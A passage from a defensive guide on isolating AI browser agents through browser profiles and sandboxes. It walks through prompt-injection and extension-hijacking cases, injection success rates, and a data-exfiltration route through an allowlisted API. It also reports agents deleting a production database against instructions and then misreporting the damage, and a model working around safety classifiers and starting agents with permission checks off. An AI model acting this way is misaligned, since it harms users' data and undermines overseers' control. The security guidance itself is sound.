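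LayerX had found a related flaw in Claude's extension earlier in 2026. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*, a minimal extension could insert code into the Claude website and send commands to the agent from there. CyberScoop's headline, *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension allowed ‘any’ other plugin*, also indicates that the attacker's extension needed very little.

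An administrator checking a profile therefore has to consider what each extension could make the agent do, in addition to how the agent might use it. An extension with limited permissions may gain access to the user's mail if it can command an agent with that access. A new profile with no extensions except the agent's own removes this risk.

### Measured success rates for prompt injection

A demonstration needs to work only once, so it is little evidence of how often an agent will follow an injected instruction. Measured rates vary widely between products. Lee and colleagues tested 100 ordinary web tasks on BrowserOS and Nanobrowser. For each task, they placed one injected instruction on the site, telling the agent to open another web address. They had adapted the wording to get past the browsers' existing defences.

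The lowest rates for browser agents come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises those for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder also reports results from an injection test by the security firm Gray Swan that is not limited to browsers.

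| Agent or model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 100 web tasks, one injected instruction each, existing defences only | 89% |
| Nanobrowser | The same | 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser use, safeguards off | 0.68% (1 of 148) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 2.0% |

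The first two rows differ partly because BrowserOS let its task planner read the web page, while Nanobrowser did not. Lee and colleagues then kept page text away from the planner in both products and had a second model compare each proposed action with the user's request. No attack succeeded after that. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 20% to 14% in BrowserOS and rose from 27% to 29% in Nanobrowser. However, the researchers had written the injected text to defeat the original defences, and an attacker who knew about the new check might succeed.

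Injections that required several actions failed in these tests, but they can succeed elsewhere. Zenity used a calendar invitation to make Comet take a long series of actions.

Anthropic's models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that, in computer-use tests with extended reasoning, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resisting injection, including in browser use. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for two later models, reports further progress against injections hidden in outside content.

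Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were independent, the result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The measured rate is also an average over scenarios the testers chose, and an attacker would look for one that works.

Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker has more attempts. On the ART benchmark, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 100. The worst result among the 14 models was 75.6% after 100 attempts, for one of Google's Gemini models. An attacker who can send many emails has many attempts. Before relying on a vendor's figure, an administrator should check how many attempts the attackers had, whether they could adapt to failures, and whether the test included safeguards that the company's own set-up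 will lack.

The zero rate for Opus 5 does not necessarily conflict with the August demonstration against Claude in Chrome, because Zenity had begun reporting the flaws months before Anthropic released the model. A perfect score also would not protect against BragJack or the forged messages, which reach the agent as if they came from its user. Even a very low rate of successful attacks may be too high for a profile signed in to admin consoles once the agent has run many times.

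### Harm outside the laboratory

The browser attacks described so far were all demonstrations. The Hacker News says that nobody had seen BragJack used in a real attack. Some secondary accounts don't make this clear. OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the harm as "direct and realized", although LayerX had stolen only its own test file.

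Malicious extensions have already harmed many people. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) reports that a Chrome extension with more than 6 million users collected everything they typed to ten popular AI models, along with the replies. It also describes a group that published legitimate extensions, spent years building a following, and then sent out malicious updates. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (September 2026) covers 19 more malicious extensions for Chrome and Edge.

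These extensions stole conversations and cryptocurrency and did not take control of agents. But they show that criminals can already get an extension into many browsers, which is all BragJack requires. Updates are a particular problem for administrators, because an extension that was harmless when they approved it can later become malicious.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that attacks on agents are rare. The service's logs identify only the user, and in Zenity's demonstration the agent reported that all was well. A victim might notice missing money or a changed password without learning that an agent was involved.

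### Accidents with no attacker

The best-known accidents involve coding agents, which write and run software. These agents had broad access to live systems without using a browser. A browser agent has similar access when it runs in an administrator's signed-in profile.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He reported that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

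Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. An agent doing development work had been able to change the production database, which holds real data. Masad announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically.

The second case is disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud business AWS, had caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. According to the newspaper, engineers had let the agent change a system, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

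Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the interruption affected only a tool that customers use to track their AWS spending, and only in one region. Amazon also said the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and that it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

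Amazon disputes how much blame the agent deserves, but its reply supports the case for limiting permissions. If Kiro's role had carried narrower permissions, the agent could not have deleted the environment.

Newer models may be less likely to make such decisions, but they still make them. The review of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task. In some cases it overstated what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off.

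A browser agent in a signed-in cloud console could cause the same kind of damage as these coding agents. Replit responded by changing what its agent could reach, and Amazon by changing who had to approve that access. For a browser agent, the equivalents are an account in a test system and approval from a second administrator.

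## Choosing what logins the agent's browser starts with

An agent can misuse only the logins it can reach, and whoever opens its browser decides which logins it starts with. The six common starting points are listed here from least to most exposed.

| Starting point | Logins the agent gets | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh temporary profile | None | Public pages and one-off tasks |
| Lasting profile used only by the agent | Those that someone has signed in to there | Repeated work on a few sites |
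| Saved login state for one site, loaded into a fresh browser | One site's, if someone saves it carefully | Many short sessions on the same site |
| Copy of the user's profile | Anything from none to all | Almost never |
| Attaching to the user's running browser | All of the user's | Brief, supervised work on a page that is already open |
| Extension inside the user's browser | All of the user's | The same |

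The order is approximate. A lasting profile that has collected 20 logins exposes more than the saved state for one site does. At every level, an agent that signs in with a restricted account is safer than one that uses an administrator account.

### Fresh and agent-only profiles

A temporary profile is an empty user data directory that the software deletes when the browser closes. Google's Chrome DevTools for agents, a program that lets an AI agent control Chrome, creates one if the developer adds the option `--isolated`. The browser starts without any of the user's logins and keeps none for the next task. This suits an agent that compares prices or reads public documents, but on a site that requires an account, someone has to sign in each time the browser starts.

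Without that option, Google's program keeps a browser profile between runs, so a login from one run is still there in the next. The profile is stored in its own directory, separate from the user's everyday profile. A developer who wants every run to start clean has to set the option.

The lasting profile can also be a deliberate choice. A person signs in once to the sites the agent needs, and the agent uses those sessions until they expire. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, works this way. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it uses none of the tabs, history, saved passwords, cookies or extensions in the user's own browser. When a site requires a login, the user types the password into a form that sends it directly to the remote browser, so the model never sees it. The model can then use the signed-in session for this task and later ones.

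Logins accumulate in a lasting profile. Anthropic's desktop app has a similar built-in browser, and *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* warns that anything the user signs in to there is available to Claude in future sessions on that computer. Someone may sign in to a bank for one task and forget about it, and a month later the agent may read a stranger's web page with the bank login still active. Using a separate profile for each kind of work reduces this risk. So does clearing a site's data after the task, which OpenAI lets users do one site at a time.

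### Saved login state for one site

After a person signs in to a site, some tools can save the browser's cookies and local storage, where sites keep data between visits. New sessions load this data and start already signed in. AWS's *Using browser profiles* describes this for the remote browsers that Amazon's cloud business rents to developers.

The main benefit of saved browser profiles is speed. AWS says in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026) that the feature cuts set-up from minutes to tens of seconds for customers who run hundreds or thousands of sessions a day. Saving two minutes on each of 1,000 daily sessions would save about 33 hours of browser time a day. Profiles can also improve security by starting each session from the same saved state. A login or hostile cookie that the agent picks up in one session then does not reach the next, unless someone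 saves that session over the original state.

Single sign-on can give the agent access to more than the one application the developer intended. If the person signed in to the site through the company's identity provider, the browser also holds the provider's cookie, and a tool that saves everything will save that too. The agent then has a way into every application the provider covers. The developer can avoid this by saving only the site's own cookies, but the agent will then need a new login when the site's session expires.

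Saved login state is as sensitive as a password, because anyone who loads it may be able to use the account without a second factor. The developer should store it with the company's other secrets and keep it out of the files the agent can read.

### Copying the user's profile

Copying the user's profile directory is meant to give the agent the user's logins in a separate browser, where it cannot disturb the user's tabs. The logins may be missing when the copy opens or stop working later, and any that do work are as dangerous as the originals.

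The first obstacle to copying a signed-in profile is encryption. On Windows, any program running under the user's name could once decrypt Chrome's cookies. Google (2024) announced app-bound encryption in July of that year. With this feature, a service with system privileges records Chrome's identity when it encrypts a cookie and decrypts it only for Chrome. The key is also tied to the machine, and Google warns that the feature will not work correctly where Chrome profiles move between computers. A profile copied from a Windows laptop to a virtual machine may therefore show the user's bookmarks but none of their logins. On macOS and Linux, Chrome relies on the system's own store for secrets, which is outside the profile directory and so is not copied with it.

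The device-bound sessions that Google released in 2026 can make a copied login fail after a delay. Chrome creates a pair of keys in the computer's security chip, including a private key that cannot leave the machine. As Ackerman and colleagues explain, the site issues only short-lived cookies and renews them when Chrome proves that it still has the private key. On another computer, a copied cookie works until it expires and then cannot be renewed, so an engineer who tests the copy immediately might conclude that it works. This affects only sites that have adopted the feature, but they include Google accounts, and Google gives administrators no way to turn it off.

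Google also looks for signs that someone is using stolen cookies, so a copied profile could trigger a security alert on the user's account.

If a copied profile works, the agent's access can be harder to end because both browsers hold the same session cookie. If the user logs out and the site ends the session on its server, both browsers lose access. But if the user only clears the cookies in their own browser or deletes the original profile, the copy stays signed in. The user then sees a login page and may assume the agent would too. An agent that clicks "Log out" can also sign the user out.

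When Anthropic's built-in browser first opens, the user can choose which sites' cookies to import from their everyday browser. Every site is selected by default. The app labels banking, email and sign-in provider sites and lists them first, but a user who confirms the list without changing it gives the agent all of these logins. On Windows, the app can import only from Firefox. Anthropic does not give a reason, but Chrome's app-bound encryption may be the cause. The owner of a company's account can turn the import off for everyone.

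Signing in again in the agent's browser avoids all of these failures. It creates a new session, which many services list separately and let the user end without affecting the user's own session.

### Chrome's debugging interface

Developers use Chrome's debugging interface to find faults in websites and run automated tests. An agent normally connects to a running browser through this interface.

Attackers increasingly used remote debugging to steal cookies after app-bound encryption made cookie files harder to read, according to *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025). People had discussed the method since 2018, and Google's internal data showed that it was becoming more popular.

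Before Chrome 136, a program could start Chrome with a command-line option that opened the debugging interface on the user's everyday profile. Chrome now ignores the option unless the command also names a different user data directory, which has its own encryption key and does not contain the user's logins. Harris advised developers to use a separate directory to keep debugging away from real profiles. For automation, he recommended Chrome for Testing, a version of the browser that kept the old behaviour.

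The change also affected developers who wanted an agent to work in their signed-in browser. In December 2025, Google announced a new way to do this, called auto-connect, which it said many users had requested. It requires Chrome 144 or later. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) describes the steps. Remote debugging is off by default, so the user must first turn it on in Chrome's developer settings. When the agent's software requests a connection, Chrome displays a dialog in which the user must click "Allow". During the connection, Chrome shows a banner across the top of the window stating that automated test software is controlling the browser.

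The two changes are consistent, because since Chrome 136 a program can no longer open the everyday profile to debugging just by starting Chrome with the right option, while auto-connect lets a person knowingly allow it. Neither change makes a signed-in browser safe on a compromised computer. Gomez (2026) reported in *Return of the Cookie Monster* that attackers who already control a machine can still use the debugging interface to steal cookies.

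### What the consent prompt covers

Clicking "Allow" approves a connection between one program and the browser. Requiring this click protects against software that tries to connect without the user's knowledge. Chrome shows the dialog for every new connection request, so approving one session does not approve the next.

Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* says that an approved agent can access all data in the browser profile, including open tabs, cookies and data that sites store in the browser. A developer who clicks "Allow" so that the agent can examine a chart also gives it access to their mail. Chrome does not show another prompt when the agent moves from the chart to the mail, or from reading a message to sending one. Any further confirmation must come from the agent's own software.

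The user also approves the connection before the agent has read anything. Google advises people to use auto-connect only with agents they trust, but a trustworthy agent can still follow an instruction injected into a page it opens ten minutes later. The banner still shows, but it looks the same whether the agent is doing the user's task or an attacker's.

Google says that the program connecting the agent to the browser runs on the user's computer and does not send browser data, session tokens or telemetry to Google. However, the agent sends what it reads to its model, which usually runs on another company's servers. Google's list of configuration options also shows two exceptions. The program collects usage statistics by default, and when it measures a page's performance, it sends the page's address to a Google service to get comparison data. An administrator whose internal addresses are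 confidential should turn both off. Another option removes sensitive network headers before they reach the agent. It is off by default but worth turning on, because these headers can contain login tokens.

### Extensions in the user's browser

An extension can give an agent the same logins without requiring the user to approve a debugging connection. The user installs it once and accepts its permissions, and the agent can then work in the browser whenever the extension is active.

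OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists broad permissions for the extension that connects Chrome to Codex, the company's coding agent. They include permission to read and change all data on all websites, manage downloads, and read and change browsing history on all of the user's signed-in devices. OpenAI recommends the extension for sites such as Salesforce, Gmail and internal tools, and the separate browser in its app for public pages.

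OpenAI adds its own controls to Chrome's. By default, Codex prompts the user before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site for one chat, allow it permanently or refuse. A separate prompt appears before Codex reads the browsing history. These prompts are more specific than Chrome's debugging dialog, so a carefully configured extension may expose less than an attached agent. But the user can turn off the website prompts, and a permanently approved site stays available to every later task.

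### OpenClaw's three profiles

OpenClaw is an agent program that people run on their own computers and can instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw's *Browser profiles* describes the three profiles that come with the program, which show how a separate browser, an attached one and an extension differ in practice.

| Profile | Browser | Logins | Must someone be at the computer to connect it? |
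|---|---|---|---|
| `openclaw` | A separate browser with its own user data directory | Only those that someone has signed in to there | No |
| `user` | The user's own Chrome, through the debugging interface | All of the user's | Yes, to click "Allow" |
| `chrome` | The user's own Chrome, through an extension | All of the user's | No |

`openclaw` is the recommended default. For tasks that need existing logins, the documentation recommends `user` when the person is at the computer to click "Allow", and `chrome` when they are away. OpenClaw's *Multi-profile and existing-session attach* notes that `user` is riskier than `openclaw` because the agent can act inside the signed-in browser.

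The same is true of `chrome`, and the advice to prefer it when the user is away is backwards for anyone with valuable logins. A person at the computer can see the agent open an unexpected page and stop it, but with `chrome` the agent has the same sessions and may have no one watching. An administrator who wants to send tasks from a phone should sign the `openclaw` profile in to the few sites those tasks need.

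The extension has two access modes. In "Selected tabs" mode, the agent can use only tabs in a group named after OpenClaw, and the user grants or withdraws access by moving a tab into or out of the group. In "All tabs" mode, it can use every ordinary tab that the user has not paused. An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation described only access through the tab group and said the user's other tabs stayed private. According to OpenClaw's *Chrome extension*, new connections now start with "All tabs", while older ones keep the mode they had. Two colleagues with the same extension may therefore have given their agents different access, so each should check the setting.

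Even "Selected tabs" mode, which hides a half-finished form in another tab, does not limit which of the user's logins the agent can use. The agent can open new tabs, which join the group automatically. These tabs have the cookies from the user's Chrome profile, so if the agent opens the company's mail in one, the mail site will treat it as signed in.

The extension excludes private browsing windows and the browser's internal pages, including other extensions' pages. This should prevent the agent from opening a password manager's extension page in a tab, but not from visiting the password manager's website.

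### Logged-out modes and separate workspaces

Consumer AI browsers have offered simpler versions of the same choice. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, had an agent that could work in logged-in or logged-out mode. In logged-out mode, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent used no existing cookies and was not signed in to any account unless the user specifically approved it. OpenAI recommended this mode to reduce the damage if an attacker got past its other safeguards.

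OpenAI no longer supports Atlas, so guides that recommend its logged-out mode are out of date. OpenAI scheduled the browser to stop working on 9 August 2026, and its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* page says Atlas receives no more updates. The page tells former users to sign in to their sites again in a new browser and not to share cookie or session files with other people.

OpenAI moved the agent's work into ChatGPT, where the user now chooses between browsers instead of modes. The cloud browser and the desktop app's built-in browser each keep their own cookies, while the Chrome extension uses the person's existing sessions. The first two start without the user's logins but remember each site the user signs in to there. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* adds that ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome when the extension could use an existing login. Accepting the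 suggestion moves the task from the agent's browser into the user's own.

Claude can make a similar switch without waiting for an answer. Users choose either the built-in browser or their own Chrome as their preference, and if that browser is unavailable, Claude tells them and continues in the other. Someone who chose the built-in browser for safety could therefore end up with the agent working in their signed-in Chrome. Claude still asks for permission before acting on a site for the first time, but removing the Chrome extension prevents the switch more reliably than setting a preference.

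Brave does not let users choose which logins the agent starts with. When a user turns on its experimental AI browsing, the browser creates a new profile for the agent that shares no cookies, logins or other site data with the regular one. Brave reasons that many people are signed in to their bank or email in their main profile, and that the separation limits the harm when other defences fail. It also decided against asking permission for each site, because frequent prompts with little context teach people to ignore them. That is a good argument for relying on the profile more than on prompts, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's site prompts may still catch an agent that visits an unexpected site.

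Separate browser windows or workspaces may still share logins. To check, a user can sign in to an unimportant account in one workspace and open the same site in another. If the second workspace is already signed in, the two share at least some cookies.

### The case for reusing a profile

People have good reasons to reuse their profiles, most commonly that logging in is slow and agents are bad at it. Google says that agents often fail when asked to sign in, and that internal dashboards are frequently behind single sign-on or a private network that an agent in a separate browser cannot get through. A person who is already signed in can start the agent on such a page immediately.

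Bot checks are another reason to use the user's own browser. OpenAI acknowledges that a website may block its cloud browser even though the site works normally in the user's own. Sites are usually less suspicious of a familiar browser on a home or office connection with cookies from earlier visits. Some sites also have no API, an interface that lets programs request data directly, so a browser is the only way to automate work on them.

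Sometimes the user needs help with the exact page in front of them. Google gives the example of a developer who has worked through a complicated checkout by hand until an error appeared. Starting again in another browser would take time and might not reproduce the error.

Most of these reasons apply equally to a lasting profile that only the agent uses. After a person signs in once in that profile, the agent stays logged in until the session expires. The browser can run on the office network and reach internal sites, and over time it collects the cookies of a returning visitor. It will probably face more bot checks than the user's browser at first. Some sites may keep blocking it because they detect the automation itself, but they may also block an agent that controls the user's browser. To use a site without an API, the agent needs a browser signed in to that site, but it doesn't need the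 user's other logins.

The one strong reason to attach an agent to the developer's own browser is to give it the exact page the developer has open. Even then, a developer who expects to need an agent's help can work in a second browser from the start. In the manual method in Google's instructions, the developer starts Chrome with a separate user data directory and an open debugging port, signs in to the site under test, and connects the agent to that browser. The agent can then work on the broken checkout page with only that site's login, and the developer's mail account stays in the other browser.

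Whether it is reasonable to reuse a signed-in profile depends on which accounts it gives access to. Someone signed in only to a streaming service and a newspaper risks little by letting an agent use their browser. For an administrator, saving a few minutes of logging in is not worth exposing admin consoles and every application behind single sign-on.

### A decision rule

Start with the first option and move on only if the task cannot work without more:

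1. If the task needs no login, use a fresh temporary profile.
2. If it needs a login, have a person sign in to the necessary sites in a profile that only the agent uses. For many short sessions on one site, save that site's login state and load it into a fresh browser each time.
3. If the task depends on a page that exists only in the user's own browser, attach for that task alone. First sign out of the identity provider, the admin consoles and anything else the task does not need, and lock the password manager. Stay and watch, then disconnect the agent and turn remote debugging off.
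4. Do not copy a whole profile, and do not leave an agent unattended in a browser that holds a person's own logins.

An administrator should stop at the second step. If the page in question is an admin console, a person should do the work.

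## Choosing a container, a virtual machine or a separate computer

A fresh browser profile keeps the user's logins away from the agent, but the browser still runs on a computer with the user's files, keys and network connection. If a download is malware, or if the agent can also run commands, an empty profile does little to protect those files, keys and network access. Protecting them requires running the browser and the agent's commands in a separate environment, which can range from a second user account on the same laptop to a provider's server.

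The browser has to run inside whichever boundary the developer picks, and this isn't automatic. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox, but it covers only the commands the agent runs, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. The agent's file tools and add-on servers run directly on the user's computer, so a browser started by an add-on server would also be outside the sandbox.

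### Separate user accounts and containers

The simplest boundary is a second account on the same operating system. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each attempt to open a file against the file's permissions, so a program running under the agent's account can't open another user's private files. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) recommends running OpenClaw from a standard account, without administrator rights. An attacker who takes over the agent can then reach that account's files but can't change the system.

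The boundary between user accounts fails if someone has left a folder open to every account, or if malware uses a kernel flaw to gain administrator rights. It also doesn't separate network access, because both accounts normally share one connection and can reach the same internal sites.

A Linux container combines several kernel features. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of files, processes and network interfaces, so a program in the container has no path to a file outside it. Capabilities split the administrator's powers into separate permissions, such as changing network settings, and the container receives only some of them. A system-call filter, usually seccomp, restricts the requests a program can make to the kernel, such as those to open a file or send data.

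The host's kernel enforces a container's isolation. If the kernel has a flaw that a program in the container can trigger with a permitted system call, that isolation fails. It can also fail without a kernel flaw if whoever starts the container gives it too many capabilities or shares a sensitive folder with it.

Companies that run many agents often use Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a group of servers. Agent Sandbox's *Computer Use* describes a Kubernetes project that gives each agent its own desktop or browser, which a person can view remotely. The developer has to add rules on what the agent can reach over the network, using a separate Kubernetes feature.

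### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them in an ordinary process, which makes a much smaller set of calls to the host. An attacker therefore has to find a flaw in gVisor, and usually another in what lies behind it. Anthropic runs code for users of its claude.ai chat service in gVisor containers, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Each session has a temporary file system on Anthropic's servers and no access to the user's own files.

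A virtual machine has its own kernel. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine, uses processor features to confine it to its own memory, and imitates devices such as a disk and a network card. Malware that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still controls only that virtual machine. To get out, it must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, an imitated device or the processor, unless the user has given it an easier way out, such as a shared folder.

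Because the hypervisor is the boundary, a virtual machine can have few protections inside it. Pluto Security examined an earlier version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which ran in a virtual machine on the user's Mac. The main service in the virtual machine ran with full administrator rights and with standard hardening options turned off. There were no firewall rules, but other layers restricted network traffic. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms for this design. It says two would survive an attacker who gained full control inside the virtual machine, and it deliberately kept the other four minimal.

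A microVM is a virtual machine that leaves out most of the emulated devices. It isolates in the same way as a full virtual machine, but it has less code to attack and starts faster. An agent that works from screenshots needs a display, which developers can provide in software.

### A separate computer or a hosted browser

With a separate physical computer, the agent and the user share no processor, memory or disk. The remaining links are the network and any accounts or synced folders that someone sets up on both machines. A spare laptop on the office Wi-Fi, for example, may reach the same file servers as the administrator's own. An air-gapped computer has no network connection, and a browser agent can't work without one, so Zheng and colleagues overstate the isolation when they write that a separate device or cloud virtual machine creates an effective "air gap".

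A hosted browser runs on a provider's servers, where the provider can enforce restrictions. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the newer cloud version of Cowork gives each session its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The sandbox can't reach private or internal addresses, or the metadata addresses from which a cloud machine can often fetch credentials. All its traffic goes through a proxy that allows or refuses each connection, and the sandbox can't change the proxy's settings. The tokens inside the sandbox expire within hours.

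In exchange, the user has to trust the provider with whatever the agent reads. Anthropic states that it processes local files on its servers when a cloud session opens them. If the agent signs in to a site in a hosted browser, the session cookie is also on the provider's machine, and the user depends on the provider to keep other customers from accessing it.

### Start-up time, memory and effort

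Firecracker is an open-source microVM that Amazon developed for its cloud. Its specification allows at most 125 milliseconds to start a minimal Linux system and at most 5 MiB of memory beyond what that system uses. Those figures don't include a browser, which needs far more of both. Pluto Security found that Cowork's full virtual machine had four processor cores, 4 GB of memory and a 10 GB disk image.

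The effort ratings here follow Anthropic's for Claude Code where it gives them. The start-up times without a named product are typical values.

| Boundary | Start-up and memory | Effort | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | No extra system to start | Low | The operating system's developers |
| Container | About a second; no second kernel | Medium, or higher for a custom one | The same, and whoever built the container's contents |
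| Container with gVisor | Slightly more; slower system calls | Medium to high | gVisor's developers, then the host system's |
| MicroVM | 125 ms and 5 MiB for Firecracker alone | High, unless a product manages it | The developers of the hypervisor and processor |
| Full virtual machine | Often tens of seconds; 4 GB for Cowork's | High | The same |
| Separate computer | A normal boot; its own hardware | High, with a second machine to update | Whoever runs the network |
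| Hosted browser | Depends on the provider | Little or none | The provider |

Start-up time is rarely the deciding factor in this choice. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says virtualisation overhead is often modest compared with the time spent on model calls, although it gives no measurements. If a task takes 40 model replies at five seconds each, or 200 seconds in total, a virtual machine that boots in 30 seconds adds 15%. The developer can avoid that delay by starting the machine before the task arrives. A microVM that boots in 125 milliseconds adds less than 0.1%.

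Memory matters more to someone who runs many agents. A server with 256 GB could hold at most 64 virtual machines of Cowork's size if each kept its full allocation. More containers usually fit because they can share memory more flexibly, but each still needs enough memory to run a browser.

Virtual machines also cause operational problems that don't appear in such figures. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Companies also complained that their endpoint detection software, which checks employees' computers for signs of attack, couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. An administrator who moves an agent into a virtual machine should therefore arrange logging from inside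 it.

### Which threats each boundary stops

The next table applies if the user has kept personal folders and keys out of the agent's environment. "With rules" means the boundary helps only if someone also restricts the environment's network access.

| Threat | Separate user | Container | gVisor | Virtual machine or microVM | Separate computer | Hosted browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the user's files | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
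| Theft of keys on disk | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malware from a download | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, unless it spreads by network | Yes, for the user's computer |
| Attack on the internal network | No | With rules | With rules | With rules | On a separate network | Usually |
| Misuse of a signed-in account | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Data sent to an allowed site | No | No | No | No | No | No |

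Files are easy to protect because an agent can't delete what it can't reach. The protection depends on which folders the user shares. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Anthropic warns developers of similar tools that a shared folder can contain a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. If a program checks the path before following the link, the agent may gain access to files outside the folder.

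In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. One of the set-up steps told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, which were stored in a file that lets programs log in without a password, and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences against prompt injection gave little help because the instruction came from the user. Running Claude Code in a virtual machine without the credentials file would have prevented Claude from sending them.

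An agent on the company network can do harm without escaping its container or virtual machine. Zheng and colleagues describe a penetration test in which testers took control of an OpenClaw agent and told it, in ordinary language, to query an internal database. The agent exported sensitive tables, and neither the firewall nor the intrusion detection system raised an alert, because the agent had legitimate access to the network. A virtual machine on an office laptop usually connects through the laptop, so it may have the same network access. A hosted browser is normally outside the company network unless someone connects it.

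The last two rows are the same for every boundary. A site accepts a valid session wherever the browser runs, so even a perfect virtual machine can't protect a signed-in mailbox. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that isolation protects the computer and network from the code Claude runs, but doesn't change what Claude can read or do with the access it has.

Data can also leave through a site that the allowlist permits. An outside researcher reported this happening in Cowork, whose allowlist had to include Anthropic's own API for the product to work. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist, and the virtual machine didn't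 prevent it even though it worked as designed.

Anthropic fixed this with another proxy, which rejects requests to Anthropic's interface unless they carry the session's own token. Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as permission for everything that anyone can do through that domain. The fix was possible because Anthropic knows its own interface and which token to expect. A company that allows a mail or document-sharing site usually can't filter that site's traffic so precisely, so it has to limit what the agent's account can do there.

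### Claude Cowork's sandbox and the real desktop

Cowork's architecture has changed twice, so older descriptions of it are misleading. In the first change, Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the local virtual machine so that Claude could still answer when the virtual machine failed. Only code execution stayed inside. Anthropic says this change had minimal security impact. That is fair for code, but Claude's file operations in connected folders then depended on the application's permission checks instead of the hypervisor.

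Sessions now run in Anthropic's cloud by default. They still run locally in existing desktop deployments. On the Pro and Max plans, they run locally only for tasks users started on their computers before 6 October 2026.

None of these versions puts the user's desktop inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists local files, Chrome and computer use among the features that reach the user's machine through the Claude desktop app, even when the session runs in the cloud. Computer use lets Claude click and type in the user's applications. Anthropic states in *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* that with this feature there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications".

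Suppose a user asks Cowork to total some invoices and enter the result in an accounting program. Claude may calculate the total with a script that runs in the isolated sandbox. If Claude has no direct connection to the accounting program and the program has no website, Claude can then open it on the user's real desktop and type in the total. Both steps happen in one conversation, and the user may not notice that the work has moved from the sandbox to the desktop.

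Anthropic compensates with controls in the application. Claude asks before using each program, and Anthropic blocks some programs by default, including trading platforms. But if Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to it. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but can't stop the page from opening with the user's cookies. Computer use was still in beta in late 2026, and Anthropic didn't offer it on its Team and Enterprise plans.

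The browsers are outside the sandbox as well. With the Chrome extension, Claude works in the user's own browser, where the network restrictions an administrator sets for Cowork don't apply. The browser built into the desktop app has separate logins, but it also runs on the user's computer and can presumably reach any internal site that computer can.

Someone who wants to isolate all of this from their own computer can install the desktop app in a virtual machine that holds no personal accounts. Claude then clicks on the virtual machine's desktop. The user should also check which services they have connected to their Claude account, since those connections work from any computer.

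### Agent containment on Windows in 2026

Microsoft spent much of 2026 adding containment for agents to Windows. Its main product is Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC. A developer lists the files and network destinations that an agent needs, and Windows enforces the list. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced a preview on 2 June with two kinds of isolation:

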